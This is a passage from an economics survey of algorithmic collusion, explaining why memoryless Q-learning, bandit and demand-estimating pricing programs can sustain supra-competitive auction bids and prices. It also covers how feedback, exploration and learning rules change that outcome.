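Banchio and Skrzypacz also added a third bid, drawn at random between 0 and 1 in each round, to represent other advertisers. If the two learners colluded perfectly against this third bid, each would bid 0.50. In the first-price auction they mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, losing much of the gain from collusion but staying well below the competitive level. In the second-price auction they bid 0.95.

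In another variation, one bidder valued the object at 1 and the other at 0.83. First-price bids stayed low while second-price bids clustered around 0.83, so the gap between the formats doesn't depend on the bidders valuing the object equally. In the second-price auction, every bid gave the weaker bidder either zero profit or a loss, so it had no profits to learn from, but most of the final pairs of bids were still static equilibria.

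### Results from other simulations

Conjeaud and colleagues also found high prices among memoryless Q-learners. In their simulations, two sellers kept prices high when both could change them at the same time, but the outcome was close to competitive when they had to take turns. In a turn-taking version with only two prices, a seller that goes back to the high price does so while its rival's price is still low, so the two can't return to high prices together. This fits the idea that collusion between such learners depends on both moving at the same time.

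Conjeaud and colleagues also warn that high exploration rates can produce prices that look collusive. Sellers who frequently choose prices at random will often charge more than the competitive price, even if they have learned nothing. Low average bids in an auction could likewise result from exploration, but a rate of 0.001 is far too small to explain the results of the 100-million-round run.

*Algorithmic Collusion in Auctions* (Rawat, 2023) tested which features of the learners and the auction matter. The January 2025 version reported lower revenue in first-price than in second-price auctions. The gap was larger when there were fewer bidders or the learners gave more weight to the future. The March 2026 version used a more systematic design for bidders who always value the object at 1. It varied ten settings at two levels each and ran 1,024 simulations of 100,000 auctions each. Average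 revenue was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price auctions, a difference that chance could easily explain. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21% of the average.

This isn't an exact replication, because Rawat averages over two or four bidders, discount factors of 0 and 0.95, minimum prices of 0 and 0.5, and learners with and without a record of the last winning bid. The effects of some settings could therefore cancel out. With two bidders, first-price revenue was about 0.06 higher on average, the opposite of what Banchio and Skrzypacz found. In a closer comparison, with two bidders who have a discount factor of 0.95 and update only the estimate for the bid they made, the model implies that first-price revenue is about 0.02 lower, far less than the original gap of 0.71. However, the model assumes that settings interact only in pairs. If low bids require several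 conditions at once, such as few bidders, no memory and high patience, it could miss most of the effect.

Two other differences may be important. Rawat's bids run from 0 to 1, which allows the lopsided second-price equilibria that Banchio and Skrzypacz's grid excludes. These equilibria may partly explain why Rawat's second-price revenue was well below 1. Rawat's learners also explored far more. In runs where the exploration rate fell steadily from 1 to 0.01 over the first 90,000 rounds, each bidder made about 45,000 random bids, compared with about 125 in the original million-round runs.

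Rawat also studied bidders whose values changed in every auction. Some used Q-learning, and others used LinUCB or Thompson sampling, which explore more selectively. LinUCB gives extra weight to bids whose payoff is still uncertain, and Thompson sampling chooses bids using a random draw from the payoffs that are plausible given the evidence.

| Learning rule | Bidders' values | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
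|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Always 1 | 0.819 | 0.813 |
| Q-learning | New in each auction | 0.432 | 0.486 |
| LinUCB | New in each auction | 0.411 | 0.507 |
| Thompson sampling | New in each auction | 0.486 | 0.532 |

When values changed, first-price revenue was 9% to 19% lower, depending on the rule. Rawat writes that the gap for Q-learners was smaller with four bidders than with two, but the paper's estimates imply almost no gap with two bidders and a gap of about 0.11 with four. When programs spread a fixed budget over many auctions, the first-price format raised 9% or 29% more than the second-price format, depending on how the program controlled its spending.

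Martin Bichler and co-authors looked for the same effect in a model closer to online advertising, in which bidders don't know each other's values. In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, they tested several widely used learning algorithms against copies of themselves and against each other. Bids moved towards the equilibrium, with no systematic tendency to fall below it. The study doesn't refute Banchio and Skrzypacz's result, because it used different algorithms and a different market, but it suggests that the result may not extend to other learning rules and markets.

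The researchers identify another possible cause of low first-price revenue. Advertisers often judge a bidding service by its return on investment, which is profit divided by the price paid. In the researchers' model, bidders who maximise this return pay less in first-price than in second-price auctions, even in equilibrium. In the example with 19 bids, if both bidders bid 0.05, each has a 50% chance of a return of 0.95/0.05 = 19, for an expected return of 9.5. Raising the bid to 0.10 wins for certain but returns only 9, so neither bidder gains by bidding more. In the second-price auction, a bidder who outbids the other still pays 0.05 and gets the full return of 19, so the only equilibrium is for both to bid 0.95.

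The learners in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations maximise profit, so this can't explain their low bids. But an advertising exchange can't conclude that bidders are colluding just because bids are low after it switches to the first-price format. Several exchanges switched from 2019 onwards, and some reported large revenue losses. They switched at different times while demand for advertising was also changing, and outsiders can't usually observe what an advertisement is worth to each bidder. Bichler and co-authors therefore limit their claim to markets with stable conditions, and don't rule out algorithmic collusion in real advertising markets.

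## Why memoryless learners collude and whether it lasts

In Banchio and Skrzypacz's 100-million-round runs, the first-price bidders never settled permanently, but they kept returning to low, equal bids. In one mathematical account of such behaviour, these returns can continue forever, but in another they eventually stop and the bidders compete.

### One cycle in numbers

We can follow a cycle step by step using the earlier settings (α = 0.05 and γ = 0.99). Suppose bidders A and B both bid 0.30 in the first-price auction. Each wins half the time, so each values this bid at 0.70/(2 × 0.01) = 35. A's random trials of 0.35 eventually raise its estimate for 0.35 above 35, and A switches to it.

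After each auction, a bidder's estimate for its preferred bid changes by 0.05 × (payoff − 0.01 × estimate). A now wins every auction and earns 0.65, while B loses every auction and earns nothing. At first, A's estimate for a bid of 0.35 rises by 0.015 a round and B's estimate for 0.30 falls by 0.0175. If B's second-highest estimate is 34, for a bid of 0.35, B switches to that bid after 58 losses. By then A's estimate for 0.35 is about 35.9.

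Both now bid 0.35 and share the wins. This is worth only 32.5 in the long run, so their estimates for 0.35 start to fall. B's estimate for 0.30 has stayed just under 34 since B stopped making that bid, so B soon prefers 0.30 again. It tries 0.30, loses to A and goes back to 0.35. A's estimate for 0.30 is still about 35, and A starts doing the same once its estimate for 0.35 drops to that level. A bidder who returns to 0.30 alone keeps losing and goes back to 0.35. But if both happen to return in the same rounds, each wins half the auctions again, their estimates for 0.30 recover towards 35, and both keep bidding 0.30.

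Both bidders still estimate that bidding 0.30 earns roughly what it did when the other also bid 0.30. That estimate is out of date, so a bidder who bids 0.30 alone because of it loses money, but both gain if they do so at the same time.

### Spontaneous coupling

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this effect spontaneous coupling and study it in a game with two actions. Two players each have two dollars, which they can keep or put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally regardless of who paid in. Each gets 2g if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets g and the other gets 2 + g. Keeping the money always earns 2 − g more than investing, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which investing is cooperation. The closer g is to 2, the less a player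 gains by defecting.

Two Q-learners in this game follow a random path, which Banchio and Mantegazza replace with a smooth one. They suppose that rounds come n times as fast and each update is one nth as large. As n grows, the randomness of individual rounds averages out, and the estimates follow a differential equation in which each estimate changes at the rate of its expected update.

In the equations, the players learn about their two actions at uneven rates. While both prefer to cooperate, each cooperates with probability 1 − ε/2 and defects with probability ε/2, so when ε is 0.1, a player updates its estimate for cooperation 19 times as often as its estimate for defection. Once both switch to defecting, the proportions reverse. The estimate for defection then falls quickly, because defecting against a defector gives a low payoff, while the estimate for cooperation hardly changes. The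 players go back to cooperating before they have learned how low the payoff from cooperating with a defector is.

Banchio and Mantegazza solve the equations for players who start with identical estimates. Cooperation can then persist if

ε < 1 − √((2−g)/g).

Below this threshold, some starting estimates lead to lasting cooperation and others to mutual defection, while above it all lead to defection. (One sentence in the paper's discussion states the reverse, but the proof supports this version.) In the smooth version, the cycles shrink to a single point, where each player values the two actions equally and divides its time between them. At g = 1.8 the threshold is 2/3, far above the exploration rates researchers normally use. With ε = 0.1, the equations imply that the players prefer cooperation about 99% of the time at g = 1.8 and 86% at g = 1.2. Neither the threshold nor these shares depend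 on α or γ.

If the players start with different estimates, the equations become chaotic, so Banchio and Mantegazza have to rely on simulations. In these, the share of time the learners spent cooperating was close to the value given by the formula. They also prove that a wide class of learning rules, including Q-learning with random exploration, can produce the same kind of resting point in any prisoner's dilemma if they update some actions' estimates much faster than others'.

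They consider spontaneous coupling a form of collusion, partly because an outsider couldn't distinguish its results from those of firms that punish each other under imperfect monitoring. Coupled sellers would have long spells of high prices and short price wars, much as in Green and Porter's model, although the learners don't start these wars to deter anyone.

### Why the cycles should eventually stop

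The August 2026 version of *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. Its theorem covers a class of two-player games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, price competition for identical goods, and first-price and second-price auctions. Xu and Zhao keep each update at its normal size and let the exploration rate approach zero instead.

The analysis begins with learners that never explore. Two such learners always end up repeating the same action as each other, and any shared action can last. For example, two bidders can stay at 0.30 forever if both estimate the value of that bid at 35 and the value of every other bid at less. Unequal bids can't last, because the loser's estimate of its bid's value keeps falling until the loser tries another bid. This fits the wide spread of final bids in the million-round first-price runs, where exploration had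 almost stopped. *Learning to Charge More* traces the idea to the economist Michael Rothschild, who showed in 1974 that a seller who learns about a price only by charging it may settle on the wrong one.

The outcome changes if the learners keep exploring, however rarely. A state is stochastically stable if the learners still spend a positive share of their time in it as exploration becomes vanishingly rare. Xu and Zhao prove that in both auction formats, only the static equilibrium is stochastically stable.

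A single random trial can't move the bidders out of the static equilibrium. When both have settled at 0.95, each values that bid at 2.5 and every lower bid at 2.475, which is the value of losing one auction and then going back to 0.95. A bidder who tries a lower bid alone does lose, so its estimate doesn't change. The bidders can leave the equilibrium only if both try lower bids in the same round, which happens in about one round in a million when ε is 0.001. But from any collusive resting point, a single trial can start a move towards the equilibrium. As ε shrinks, simultaneous trials become much rarer than single ones, so the learners spend almost all their time in the static equilibrium.

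The auction example needs two small adjustments to meet the theorem's conditions. Xu and Zhao let tied bidders share the object instead of tossing a coin, so that the estimates can settle exactly. They also assume that a bidder can strictly gain by outbidding at every tie below the top bid. This assumption fails at 0.90 in the first-price auction with bids up to 0.95, because matching and outbidding earn the same there. Lowering the top bid to 0.94 would satisfy the condition and change little else.

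### How failed price wars bring learners closer to competition

Each bidder can gain by outbidding the other until both reach the top, but the result is not obvious, because learners often overvalue high bids and so turn back on the way up. Suppose both bid 0.30 in the first-price auction and A tries 0.80 at random. A wins and earns 0.20, so its estimate for 0.80 moves towards 0.20 + 0.99 × 35 = 34.85. This is the correct value of bidding 0.80 once and then returning to 0.30. But if A later loses repeatedly at 0.30, it may switch to 0.80 and stay there, which is worth only 20 even if it wins every auction. Its estimate for 0.80 then falls although it keeps winning, and eventually it gives up on that bid too. Both bidders can return to low bids this way and start outbidding each other again.

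Xu and Zhao's proof uses the fact that the bids cycle while the estimates don't. A bidder abandons a bid only after its estimate for that bid has fallen below its estimate for another bid. So every failed climb leaves some high bid with a lower estimate than before, even if the bidders return to their starting bids. Xu and Zhao therefore measure the distance from equilibrium first by one bidder's estimates for the most competitive bids, and only then by the bids.

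Suppose B makes all the random trials for a long stretch. Each trial can start another round of outbidding, and each failed round lowers some of A's inflated estimates, with nothing to raise them again. Eventually A values every bid except 0.95 at less than 2.5, the value of sharing the wins at 0.95. A then stays at 0.95, and B can do no better than match it. Such a stretch is extremely unlikely, but it requires only one trial at a time, so it is far more likely than a double trial once ε is small enough.

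### Why competition takes so long to arrive

In ordinary simulations both bidders explore, and trying a bad bid inflates its estimate again. Each update moves the bid's estimate a fraction α(1−γ) of the way towards the value of earning the latest payoff forever, and αγ of the way towards the bidder's highest estimate. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, these fractions are 0.05% and 4.95%. The preferred bid already has the highest estimate, so only the smaller fraction affects it and its estimate changes slowly. When the bidder tries another bid, the larger fraction also moves that bid's estimate towards the highest one.

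Suppose A's estimate for 0.80 has fallen to 25. One random trial of 0.80 while both bidders are at 0.30 raises the estimate by about 0.49. If A later bids 0.80 regularly, each loss lowers the estimate by only about 0.0125, so undoing that one trial takes about 40 losses.

Xu and Zhao approximate the whole process as a random walk. The learners start L steps from the static equilibrium. In each unit of time they move one step closer with probability p, move one step back with probability q, and otherwise stay where they are. They can't move back beyond the starting point. The expected time to reach the equilibrium is

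L/(p−q) + q/(p−q)² × [(q/p)^L − 1].

With L = 20, p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, the time is about 180 steps (200 − 20). Swapping p and q gives about 99,500 steps, because (0.3/0.2)^20 is over 3,300. If p and q are both 0.25, the time is 840 steps, from the separate formula L(L+1)/(2p). Doubling L to 40 raises the 180 steps to only 380 and the 99,500 steps to more than 330 million.

To estimate L, p and q, Xu and Zhao simulated price competition with 100 possible prices and an exploration rate of one in ten billion, running each simulation until it reached the static equilibrium. The formula closely matches the average times this took. But they observe only one average for each setting, so they have to assume that L depends only on α(1−γ), and that p and q depend on αγ and on how the learners explore. The close match supports the general pattern more than any particular values of p and q.

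When both learners explored at random, the walk usually drifted away from the equilibrium, but when at least one of them never tried unprofitable prices, it drifted towards the equilibrium and prices became competitive in a reasonable time.

A higher γ lengthens the walk and weakens its drift towards the equilibrium, so the time to reach equilibrium rises very steeply. This may be why Banchio and Skrzypacz found no competitive outcomes among three first-price bidders after raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999. The learning rate α has a less regular effect, because lowering it lengthens the walk but shifts its drift towards the equilibrium. At γ = 0.75, the time first rises as α falls, then drops sharply when the drift changes direction, and then rises again.

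### Where the two accounts conflict

Xu and Zhao tested Banchio and Mantegazza's predictions by simulating the investment game with other settings. The last column of the table gives the approximate number of random moves, ε/(α(1−γ)), that a learner makes while the estimate for its preferred action adjusts.

| Change in the settings | Banchio and Mantegazza's equations | Xu and Zhao's simulations | Random moves per adjustment, after the change |
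|---|---|---|---|
| ε from 0.1 to 0.00001 | More cooperation, at more values of g | Less cooperation for g up to 1.6 | 0.02 |
| γ from 0.99 to 0.01 | No effect | Much less cooperation for g up to 1.6 | 2 |
| α from 0.05 to 0.005, with ε = 0.00001 | No effect | Cooperation only for g above about 1.8 | 0.2 |

The last column suggests why the predictions failed. The smooth equations work well only if each learner makes many random moves in that time, so that luck averages out and the two learners' estimates stay close. The number of random moves is about 20 in Banchio and Mantegazza's own simulations, where their formula fits. When it is small, one learner discovers well before the other that defection is profitable. Their estimates then drift apart, and once both have settled on defection, they rarely stop. Xu and Zhao see the third test as especially damaging, since a smaller α should make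 the approximation better. But at that test's low exploration rate, α would have to be about 0.00005 to bring the number back to 20.

The two theorems are compatible because they take different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza hold ε fixed and let the size of the updates shrink toward zero, while Xu and Zhao hold the size of the updates fixed and let ε shrink toward zero. Banchio and Mantegazza's approximation theorem also guarantees that the smooth path stays close to the random one only for a fixed length of time, so it doesn't rule out a rare sequence of random outcomes that eventually ends the cooperation.

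Neither limit describes the auction simulations well. With ε = 0.001, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, each bidder makes about two random bids, spread over 19 possible bids, in the time its estimates take to adjust. That is too few for the smooth equations and too many for Xu and Zhao's analysis, which requires the estimates to settle between one random bid and the next.

### Nearby bids or very high ones

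The accounts also differ on why low bids last in the first-price auction. Banchio and Skrzypacz point to the winner's incentive to win by as little as possible, which keeps bids low when the bidders meet again. Xu and Zhao think that random trials of very high bids matter more. When both bidders bid 0.30 in the second-price auction, a trial bid of 0.80 earns 0.70 and moves the estimated value of bidding 0.80 towards 35.35. This is more than the 35 from staying at 0.30, so high trial bids lead second-price bidders directly out of collusion. In the first-price auction, the same trial moves the estimate towards 34.85, which is too low to make the bidder switch but far more than 0.80 is worth as a regular bid.

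To compare the two effects, Xu and Zhao simulated auctions in which the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids. In some simulations the bidders experimented only with their best reply, which in the first-price auction is usually one step above the rival's bid. The number of trials needed to reach competition then grew from one in the second-price auction to more than 10,000 in the first-price auction. When the bidders also tried very high bids, the number of trials grew much faster as the winner's own bid gained weight.

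First-price bids also stayed low in Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment with local exploration, so high trial bids aren't necessary for low bids to last a million rounds. But a bidder in their standard million-round runs makes about 125 random bids, far fewer than the 10,000 trials that even the best-reply simulations needed, so runs of that length can't show whether collusion would eventually end. The two explanations are compatible, since the winner's incentive affects where the bidders meet after a spell of unequal bids, and high trial bids affect how many such spells it takes to reach 0.95.

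### Learners that avoid bad actions

Xu and Zhao's theorem requires learners to keep trying actions that look bad about as often as actions that look nearly best. Many learning programs don't do this. Under Boltzmann exploration, a common alternative, the probability of trying an action falls exponentially with the gap between its estimated value and the highest estimate.

Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, analysed this kind of exploration in the prisoner's dilemma. Earlier researchers had argued that if Q-learners ever settle, they must settle on a Nash equilibrium, because a learner whose rival has stopped changing will find its best reply. Waltman and Kaymak showed that this isn't always so. Their learners have no memory and a learning rate of 1, so the estimate for an action is simply the last payoff it earned. Let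 w be the payoff when both cooperate, v the payoff when both defect, and u the payoff from cooperating against a defector. As exploration becomes very rare, the learners end up cooperating if

w − v > 2(v − u),

and defecting if the inequality is reversed.

The condition compares how hard it is to leave mutual cooperation with how hard it is to leave mutual defection. While both learners cooperate, each estimates the value of cooperation at w and of defection at v, its payoff the last time both defected. Cooperation ends if either learner tries defection once, despite estimating its value as lower by w − v. While both defect, each estimates the value of defection at v and of cooperation at u. They return to cooperation only if both try it in the same round, each despite estimating its value as lower by v − u. Mutual cooperation lasts longer than mutual defection if w − v is more than twice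 v − u.

In the investment game, this condition holds when g is above 1.5. Harrington's game of low and high prices is on the boundary, since 4 − 2 = 2 × (2 − 1). If learners explore uniformly at random, the gaps don't affect how often they try an action. A single trial is then always more likely than a double one, so the learners end up defecting, as in Xu and Zhao's theorem.

*Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) extends the analysis to other learning rates and derives a formula for whether the players cooperate, given the learning rate and the payoffs. According to *Learning to Charge More*, memoryless players using Boltzmann exploration can cooperate in the long run only if they learn fast enough. Xu and Zhao acknowledge that such exploration favours collusion and leave it out of their theorem. This seriously limits how far the theorem applies to commercial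 software, because a company loses money on every bad price its program tries and so has good reason to choose a program that avoids them.

The theorem also doesn't cover games in which firms choose quantities, because a firm that produces more than its rival doesn't take all the customers. Waltman and Kaymak's 2008 experiment in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, which Calvano and colleagues cite, used such a game. Its firms generally colluded, though usually not fully. Xu and Zhao report that a companion paper extends their analysis to these games.

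### Learning while the rival is experimenting

Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, attributes high prices to the early period, when both learners experiment heavily. During this period, each learner estimates what its prices earn against a rival that often chooses at random. These estimates change slowly and can be far from what the prices earn once both learners consistently choose the prices they rate highest. If both reduce their experiments at the same time, neither may learn that undercutting is profitable, and prices can settle well above the static equilibrium. This explanation does not require cycles, memory or concern for future profits.

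This explanation fits Banchio and Skrzypacz's million-round auctions, in which the final bids depended on which bids did well during the early, almost random play. But early experimentation can't explain why low bids kept coming back throughout the 100-million-round runs, in which the exploration rate never changed.

Lambin studied a market in which an established seller has finished exploring by the time a new seller arrives. From then on only the new seller explores, and prices fall to the static equilibrium. Xu and Zhao agree about the effect of one-sided exploration, and their proof depends on a period of it. The established seller's inflated estimates can only fall, because it no longer tries the prices that would raise them. Two identical programs that start learning on the same day are therefore more likely to end up with high prices than two that start a year apart, provided the older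 one has stopped exploring by then.

### How long the long run is

Each step of the random walk takes 1/ε rounds, the average time between one learner's random moves. If ε is 0.001, the walk of 99,500 steps takes about 100 million auctions. Two advertisers who met in 10,000 auctions a day would need 27 years. Two shops that changed their prices once a day would need almost 500 years for even the favourable walk of 180 steps. Hardly any market keeps the same competitors, costs and software for that long. Many programs also explore less over time, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

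The theorem still helps diagnose why learners that keep exploring at random bid low. It implies that they haven't learned enough, so anything that helps them learn sooner what outbidding earns should shorten the collusion. The theorem is much less useful for predicting revenue because it gives the same long-run outcome for both auction formats, whereas average revenue in Banchio and Skrzypacz's million-round runs differed by 0.71. An auctioneer would need to know how fast bidding in each format approaches that outcome, and so far the only estimates come from simulations.

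Collusion between memoryless learners could also end much sooner if one owner bought better software. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found in simulations that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit simple learners that seem to collude. In the cycle of bids between 0.30 and 0.35, a program that could predict its rival's behaviour could bid 0.35 and earn 0.65 a round, instead of an average of 0.35, for the 58 auctions before the rival changed its bid.

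## How feedback and the learning rule change the result

In equilibrium theory, publishing every bid makes collusion easier because each bidder can see whether the other has deviated. For example, two first-price bidders who act alike can collude if they see all bids, but not if they learn only who won. The effect is the opposite for memoryless learners, which can't use a rival's bid to detect cheating but can use it to correct their estimates. In the first-price auction, this makes them compete.

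### Learning from bids not made

A first-price bidder who sees that its rival bid 0.30 can work out what every other bid would have earned: nothing for 0.25, 0.65 for 0.35 and 0.05 for 0.95. Under synchronous updating, the learner uses these hypothetical payoffs to revise all 19 estimates after each auction:

Q(b) ← (1−α)Q(b) + α[payoff that b would have earned + γ max Q], for every bid b.

The learners described so far used asynchronous updating, which revises only the estimate for the bid actually made.

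The term γ max Q is the same for every bid, so it cancels from the difference between any two bids' estimates. After each auction, with α = 0.05, that difference moves a twentieth of the way towards the difference between what the two bids would have earned in that auction. The learner's preferred bid therefore comes to depend only on what each bid would have earned in recent auctions, and γ no longer affects it.

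In the earlier example with both bidders at 0.30, an asynchronous learner had to try 0.35 about 40 times before it switched to that bid, which took about 760,000 rounds. A synchronous learner gets the same information from every auction, whatever it bids, so it switches after about 40 rounds.

The larger difference comes after both bidders have moved to 0.35. Asynchronous learners return to 0.30 because their estimates for it are outdated. Synchronous learners have more accurate estimates because they see in every auction that 0.30 would have lost. Their estimate for 0.30 falls relative to the others, while 0.40 looks better than 0.35, so they keep raising their bids and both earn less. Banchio and Skrzypacz describe this as a kind of short-sightedness, because the hypothetical payoff from 0.30 leaves out the chance that the rival would return to 0.30 too.

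In 500 simulations of the first-price auction with synchronous updating, bids ended close to the static equilibrium, but they didn't always stay there. Banchio and Skrzypacz show bids that drop and then climb back one step at a time, a pattern known as an Edgeworth cycle. The update rule explains how a cycle can start. After both learners have bid 0.95 for a long time, each one's estimate for 0.95 is only 0.025 above its estimate for 0.15. If the rival then bids 0.10 at random, a bid of 0.15 would have earned 0.85, while 0.95 would have earned only 0.05. The update raises the estimate for 0.15 by about 0.04 relative to the estimate for 0.95, which reverses their order. The learner drops to 0.15, the rival responds by dropping to 0.20, and the two outbid each other back to the top. Frequent random bids could therefore keep revenue below 0.95 even with full feedback.

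Google began giving bidders this kind of information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions to the first-price format and started reporting the minimum bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz think this decision fits their result, though it doesn't test the result because Google changed the format and the feedback together. According to their later survey, Banchio and Mantegazza identified the least feedback that guarantees competition in a class of auctions. After each auction, every bidder has to see the outcome that each of its other possible bids would have produced.

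### The same effect in price competition

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, found the same contrast between synchronous and asynchronous learners in a market with two sellers of identical goods. The buyer buys one unit at any price up to 10, each unit costs 2 to supply, and the sellers choose from 100 prices between 0.1 and 10. The programs give no weight to future profits. Across 100 simulated runs, the median price for synchronous learners quickly fell to just above cost, while the median for asynchronous learners stayed far above it. With five sellers, even asynchronous learners ended near the competitive price.

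Asker and colleagues also tried to make asynchronous learners compete by having them experiment at random for twice as long as they normally took to settle. This lowered prices only a little. Prices fell much more when the learning rule included the fact that customers buy no more at a higher price. A learner that sells nothing at 7 can then lower its estimates for 8 and 9 without trying those prices, because it would have sold nothing at them either. It doesn't need to observe the rival's price to do this.

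They doubt that a real pricing program would ignore such information, since even a shopkeeper who sees what sells at one price draws conclusions about other prices. They think actual programs fall somewhere between the two kinds of updating. This is a reason for caution about the low bids in Banchio and Skrzypacz's main simulations, which come from one end of that range.

Asker and colleagues proved that the static equilibrium is the only resting point for synchronous learners that care only about current profit. Xu and Zhao prove a stronger result for their class of games, each of which has a single strict equilibrium. In these games, synchronous learners with any γ below 1 reach the static equilibrium from any starting estimates, even if they never explore. With feedback, there is therefore no need to work out which states are stochastically stable.

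### When more information lowers revenue

Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that publishing bids could still lead to collusion, because bidders might switch to programs that remember recent bids. Those programs could learn to collude in ways that memoryless programs can't, for instance by taking turns. Asker and colleagues found that when programs remember the last prices and give weight to future profits, even synchronous learners charge more than the static equilibrium price, though considerably less than asynchronous learners.

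Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, studied the auctions that search engines use to sell advertising space. Three advertisers value a click at 3, 2 and 1, and compete for two positions that bring five and two clicks. The highest bidder gets the better position, and each winner pays the next-highest bid for each click. In one set of simulations, the programs received all the bids from the previous round, stored them and updated synchronously. In the other, they received only their own payoff, kept no record and updated asynchronously. Hiding the bids raised the auctioneer's revenue by 22%.

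This comparison changes both the memory and the updating rule, so the 22% is their combined effect. Memory may matter because programs that condition on past bids can respond to each other. But the auction has many static equilibria, and this alone could reverse the effect of better estimates. Decarolis and colleagues' competitive benchmark is an equilibrium in which the second and third advertisers bid 1.6 and 1, so revenue is 5 × 1.6 + 2 × 1 = 10. Bids of 3, 1 and 0.2 are also an equilibrium, because no advertiser gains by changing its bid alone, but revenue is only 5 × 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 5.4. Learners that estimate the value of every bid correctly could settle on these bids without making a mistake or threatening anyone.

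Xu and Zhao likewise attribute the conflict between their results and those of Asker and colleagues to the number of equilibria. They consider it an open question which equilibrium each kind of updating selects. An auctioneer deciding whether to publish bids therefore has to know both what the bidders' programs do with the information and whether the auction has a single equilibrium.

### Experiments that move together

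Bandit algorithms, like Q-learning, can lead to high prices without memory of past play. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among several options and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. A common version, UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the option with the highest average payoff so far plus a bonus that is larger for options it has seldom tried. UCB works well when each option's average payoff stays the same, but those averages can shift when a rival changes prices.

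Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, had sellers use UCB independently and found that prices could end well above the competitive level because the sellers' price experiments became correlated. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) summarise the theoretical part of *Algorithmic Collusion* in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*. That part assumes that sales have no random component. Both sellers then have the same records after two rounds, and they always choose the same price from the third round on.

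This can happen in Harrington's game of low and high prices. Suppose seller A tries the low price first and then the high one, while B tries them in the opposite order. In the first round A earns 6 and B earns 1, and in the second these earnings are swapped. Both have now recorded 6 for the low price and 1 for the high price. Because they follow the same rule and nothing is random, they choose the same price in every later round. From then on the high price always earns 4, the low price always earns 2, and neither seller earns 6 again by undercutting the other. The bonus for seldom-tried prices eventually makes both return to the high price, and they come to prefer it as new results outweigh the first two.

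According to Baek and colleagues, Douglas and co-authors have extended the result to all bandit algorithms that make no random choices, as long as both sellers use the same one. This perfect coordination is fragile because random differences in sales or a small difference in the software can make the sellers' records diverge. Hansen and co-authors included random sales in their simulations and found that prices were high when each experiment was informative relative to the noise, and close to the static equilibrium when it was not.

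### Sellers who leave rivals out of their demand estimates

Many firms estimate a demand curve from their own past prices and sales, and then charge the price that the curve suggests is most profitable. Baek and colleagues analyse firms that do this without taking their rivals' prices into account. Each firm's true sales are

a − b × (own price) + c × (average of rivals' prices) + noise,

where b is larger than c and both are positive. The firm fits a straight line to its own prices and sales, and updates it every round.

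With two firms, no costs, a = b = 1 and c = 1/2, the static equilibrium price is 2/3 and the price that maximises joint profit is 1. If a firm raises its price by 0.10 while its rival stays put, it loses 0.10 units of sales. If the rival raises its price by 0.10 too, it loses only 0.05. A firm that ignores the rival attributes the whole change in sales to its own price, so when prices move together, customers look half as sensitive as they are. The fitted slope is

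−b + c × (covariance of own and rival prices)/(variance of own price),

which is −1 if the two prices are uncorrelated and −0.5 if they always move together. In the first case, the firms' price choices lead towards 2/3. In the second, they lead to 1, the monopoly price.

Baek and colleagues study why the prices of independent firms would move together. Their firms first set prices independently and at random for a number of rounds, then always charge the price they estimate is best. Suppose two firms both explore prices around 0.50. The best reply to 0.50 is 0.625, so both start to raise their prices at the same time. Each loses fewer customers than it expected, concludes that demand is insensitive to price, and raises its price again. Their central theorem shows that this common movement sustains itself. Prices end above the static equilibrium if all firms explore, on average, above their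 best replies to one another's average prices, or if all explore below them.

Baek and colleagues also calculate the final price when firms explore around the same average price, in the limit of very little random variation and a very long time. Starting prices below 2/3 or above 1 lead to the monopoly price of 1, while a starting price between 2/3 and 1 persists. For example, firms that start at 0.80 end at 0.80, with a fitted slope of −0.75. At that price each earns 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. Either could earn 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 by cutting its price to 0.70, but the fitted line makes 0.80 look best. More random variation in the early prices brings the outcome closer to 2/3, because each firm then sees more of what happens when only its own price changes.

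They also simulated this kind of pricing in a model of the Boston rental market with 801 representative apartments, each priced separately. Rents ended above the competitive level under most starting conditions, and most of the increase came within 50 rounds. The model assumes that Boston's observed rents are competitive, so the simulations show how such software could raise rents but not whether Boston's rents are already above the competitive level.

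*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies almost the same sellers but lets them keep experimenting. Each seller adds an independent random amount to its chosen price in every round. If the size of these experiments never shrinks, the chosen prices converge to the static equilibrium. The proof requires the experiments to be strong compared with the effect of rivals' prices, but prices also converged in simulations that violated this condition by a wide margin.

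If sellers experiment with prices less and less over time, average prices can settle at many different levels, depending on chance. In one of Wu and Zeevi's examples, the competitive price is about 1.56 and the joint-profit price about 2.08. The sellers reduced their experimentation at a rate that would be nearly ideal for a monopolist. One run ended near the competitive price, another near the joint-profit price, and a third had no clear outcome. Most runs ended above the competitive price when both sellers reduced their experimentation at the same rate, but prices stayed close to competitive when one experimented much more than the other. Wu and Zeevi therefore interpret high prices as "failures to learn" and doubt that they would persist between sellers who differ in ordinary ways.

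The two papers are compatible because the firms in Baek and colleagues' model stop experimenting after the initial phase. Baek and colleagues report that two other 2026 papers, by Light and Wang and by Yang and co-authors, also find competitive prices when independent experiments continue. In those papers, prices rise only if something else links the sellers, such as correlated experiments or imitation. The main uncertainty is therefore how real firms experiment. Continued experiments reduce a seller's revenue in every round, so it has a reason to stop them, though it could also avoid the problem by including rivals' prices in its estimates.

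### Learners with little regret

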